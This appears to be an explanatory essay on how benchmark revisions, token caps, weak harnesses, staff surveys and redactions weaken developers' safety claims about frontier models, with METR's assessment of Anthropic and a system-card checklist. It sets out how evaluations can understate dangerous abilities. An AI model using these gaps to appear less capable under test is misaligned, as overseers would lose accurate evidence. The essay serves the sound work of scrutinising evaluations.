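| The model scores below a danger level | The old cut-off may stand for a different level of ability | A near-perfect score can't rule out a dangerous ability | Staff judgment or indirect evidence has to fill the gap |
| It is no more capable than its predecessor | The two models' scores come from different tests | Both models score near the maximum, which hides any gap | The new model has no score to compare |
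| Progress has not accelerated | A jump or dip at the revision can look like a change of pace | The trend flattens even if models keep improving | The series stops before the newest models |
| It is safer than a rival's model | The companies may have used different versions | Both models look the same | Each company picks its own substitute |

Grading that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. This loses the developer customers when the test is used to judge a product, but makes the model look safer when the test is for dangerous abilities. Contamination, where the model has already seen the answers, has the opposite effect because it raises the score. If a contaminated model still scores below the danger level, its real ability is probably lower than its score.

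### "The model scores below a danger level"

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly to support a claim of this kind. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, then had a risk category for model autonomy, and the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of that category's Medium level. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified in the best harness OpenAI tried.

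Some of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. If OpenAI had set the Medium level at 25%, the revision alone would have pushed GPT-4o's score past it. OpenAI was less exposed to this problem because it used the benchmark as one of several tests and knew that scores could vary with the harness. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier set, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on which harness was used.

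No single public benchmark seems to have replaced Verified in OpenAI's policy. The company now assesses AI self-improvement and rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in that category, so it still has to support the claim that Astra is below Critical. In November it also published data on its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks are closer to AI self-improvement than bug fixes in public Python projects are, but outsiders can't rerun them, and OpenAI presents the figures as indicators without a pass mark.

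Anthropic faced the same problem in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests for autonomy. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

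The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. That covered estimates of both 1% and 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. Five of the 16 employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One participant had never answered the question directly, so METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

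METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, but it pointed out that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. The survey's title and introduction also told staff that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and adding an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

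METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own test results and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence, but evidence from use only becomes available after release, so it can't support the decision to release a model.

A low score can also come from stopping the test too early. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on each task. *More compute, more capability* describes what happened when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised that cap in steps. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10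 million would have reported that no model could complete it.

AISI found that the compute an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Extra compute didn't help on the medical test HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because an agent can't test medical advice the way it can test a program by running it.

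To restore a claim that a model is below a danger level, a developer needs a test that the model still mostly fails in a strong harness, with a budget large enough that more tokens no longer help. The developer also has to reset the cut-off, and can do so by running earlier models whose abilities are already known from experience on the new test. If no such test exists, the developer should argue that its safeguards would prevent misuse instead of arguing that the model lacks the ability. That requires different evidence, such as attempts by outside experts to get past the safeguards.

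### "It is no more capable than its predecessor"

A developer can apply an old safety assessment to a new model by claiming that the new model is less capable than one already assessed. The February Risk Report, for instance, covered Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, but not Claude Mythos Preview. A saturated test is a poor basis for deciding which models are less capable.

Suppose an old model passes 96 of 100 tasks and its successor passes 98. The difference could easily be chance, so a developer could truthfully report no significant improvement. But the new model failed half as often, and the two models might differ widely on harder tasks. When both models pass nearly every task, failing to find a significant difference is very weak evidence that they are equally capable.

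A tight compute limit can hide a gap in the same way, because newer models tend to make better use of extra tokens. AISI measured this effect on narrow cyber tasks by estimating the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

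The gap between them is about 80 minutes at the lower budget and about 10 hours at the higher one. If a new model looks similar to its predecessor at 2.5 million tokens, that is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with 50 million.

Average scores can also hide changes on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A new model could therefore have the same average as its predecessor while being better at a dangerous task and worse at a harmless one.

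The best fix is to rerun the old model on the new test, with the same harness and budget as the new model, and compare the two models task by task. The developer should also report the largest improvement consistent with the results, because "at most three points better on each dangerous ability" is a much stronger claim than "no significant difference".

### "Progress has not accelerated"

A claim about the pace of AI progress needs a series of measurements that has no unexplained breaks and is long enough to show both the earlier rate and the recent one. METR's time horizon was meant to provide such a series. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human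 time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, since an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. It doesn't mean that GPT-5 can solve every shorter task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

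To find the point where success falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that a model usually fails, and it has been running out of them. In January 2026, it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Estimates for existing models changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In May, when it added Mythos Preview, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

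This severely weakens any claim about the pace of progress. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the uncertainty about this model equals about 15 months of progress, so the model could be far ahead of the old trend or well behind it.

On 20 November, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For very long tasks, METR has to rely partly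 on estimates of how long people would take. If those estimates were all double the true times, models that reached the long tasks would seem to have gained an extra doubling.

The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design task supports a claim that current models can't run a research programme alone, but it is a poor early warning because if every model gets zero, nobody can tell which one came closest.

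Kinniment and colleagues fit a new index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Before switching from one to the other, a forecaster should check how many older models have values on both.

The compute limit affects the trend as well as the scores. Using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to the original estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. Raising the cap partway through a series would therefore create a false acceleration, but an evaluator who never raised it could miss a real one.

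### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said it had not reached the threshold. But it lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

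The public version of the report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered a figure above two plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it led readers to think Anthropic was further from the threshold than the company believed.

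METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and then, on 5 November, published its estimate that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. The main public evidence for this is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the alternative estimates.

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier |
|---|---|
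| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval for Anthropic's models includes the threshold of two, so the index can't show whether the company has crossed it. Other choices widen the range further, and one of the most important is the date at which the trend is assumed to bend. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April, it estimated an acceleration of 1.86 times if the bend came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it came at Opus 4.6. The later date left only about two months of data after the bend.

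The trend also depends on which models are included. It includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider could therefore conclude that progress has not accelerated when an employee, on the same day, could see that it has.

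METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A policy can avoid such disputes by stating in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable. If Anthropic's rule had taken effect whenever the 95% interval included a speed-up of two, METR's estimate would have triggered it, and there would have been no need to settle whether 1.9 counted as below the threshold.

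#### What the public evidence leaves out

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder McCandlish is quoted as saying that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies accelerate. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

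The second reason is serious because releasing the full evidence might increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But it doesn't apply equally to all the evidence. Outsiders could use scores and completion dates for unreleased models to test the trend without revealing to rivals how Anthropic trained those models, and AECI scores for two internal models have since appeared in Kaplan's December article. The redacted analysis of possible bottlenecks is harder to replace. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it received more information.

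METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free tokens. Its access still depends on the company's consent, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this makes critics doubt how well METR can act as a check. In the review of the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing.

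The larger limit is the kind of work the index covers. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other work.

In OpenAI's data on real research, its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks does suggest a 50% horizon of only a few hours, far below the 16 hours at which METR's older test became unreliable.

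That is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of a real research project AI can finish. It is weaker evidence about the pace, because the mix of real tasks can change. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for serving models, the agents' average success rate would be 52%. If staff then made the harder work 70% of the tasks, the average would fall to about 41% with no change in the model.

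A developer that wants to show its progress has not accelerated should publish a series of test results that includes its unreleased models and their completion dates. It should also report how the result changes with the date chosen for a bend in the trend. It should keep the compute limit constant in one version of the series and raise it in another. It also needs to rerun earlier models on a fixed sample of open-ended work, so that the claim doesn't rest entirely on tasks a computer can mark.

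### "It is safer than a rival's model"

A company testing its model for dangerous abilities has a reason to stop early, since a weak harness or a small budget makes the model look safer. GPT-4's range of scores on SWE-bench Lite shows how large the effect could be. A company that tested it in the worst harness would have reported about a tenth of the score of a company that used the best.

The companies' figures on acceleration can be misread in the same way. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. The first rate is about 1.2 times the second, well below the 1.9 that METR found for Anthropic. This gap doesn't show that AI is speeding up research much less at OpenAI, because the 1.2 compares two different indices over overlapping periods,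 while the 1.9 compares one company's models before and after a certain date.

There are two possible explanations for why the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times in METR's comparison across developers. The index scores may have been too low for Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the index may understate what Claude can do relative to its rivals.

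Employees' opinions are also hard to compare. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. One company's answers can't be converted into the other's. The 12-fold figure also can't be a direct measure of progress, since METR put the increase in pace at about twofold.

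A missing result doesn't show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, since it may only mean that nobody had time to run the test. In the version of its time-horizon page that described the 16-hour limit, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement, and told readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

To support a claim that one model is safer than a rival, an independent evaluator should run both on the same version of the test, with equal budgets and the best harness available for each. Even then, a lower score shows only that a model is less able to do harm. A model with more dangerous abilities could still be safer in practice if it refuses harmful requests more reliably and its developer monitors it better, so the evaluator also has to compare behaviour and safeguards.

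### A checklist for reading a system card

1. Which version of the test did the developer use? Look for the version number, the number of tasks and the date of the run. If any of these differs from the previous system card, don't compare the scores until you know why.
2. What harness did the model run in? For a dangerous ability, it should be at least as good as the tools that a capable user could buy or build. If the developer used a simpler one, treat the score as a minimum.
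3. How much compute could the model use? The card should give the limit on tokens and attempts per task, and show whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.
4. Did the developer rerun the old model? A score copied from an earlier card may come from a different version, harness or budget. Without a rerun, a claim that the new model is no more capable has little support.
5. What did the developer drop, and why? Put the previous card's list of tests beside the new one. For each missing test, look for a reason and a replacement, and check whether the replacement is another test, a staff survey or a general judgment. If the card gives no explanation, assume that the old claim has lost its evidence.
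6. Who decided that the model was safe enough? Find out who set the danger level, who judged whether the model had reached it, and whether the cut-off existed before the results came in. If outsiders reviewed the evidence, check what they could see and whether the developer could edit or block what they published.
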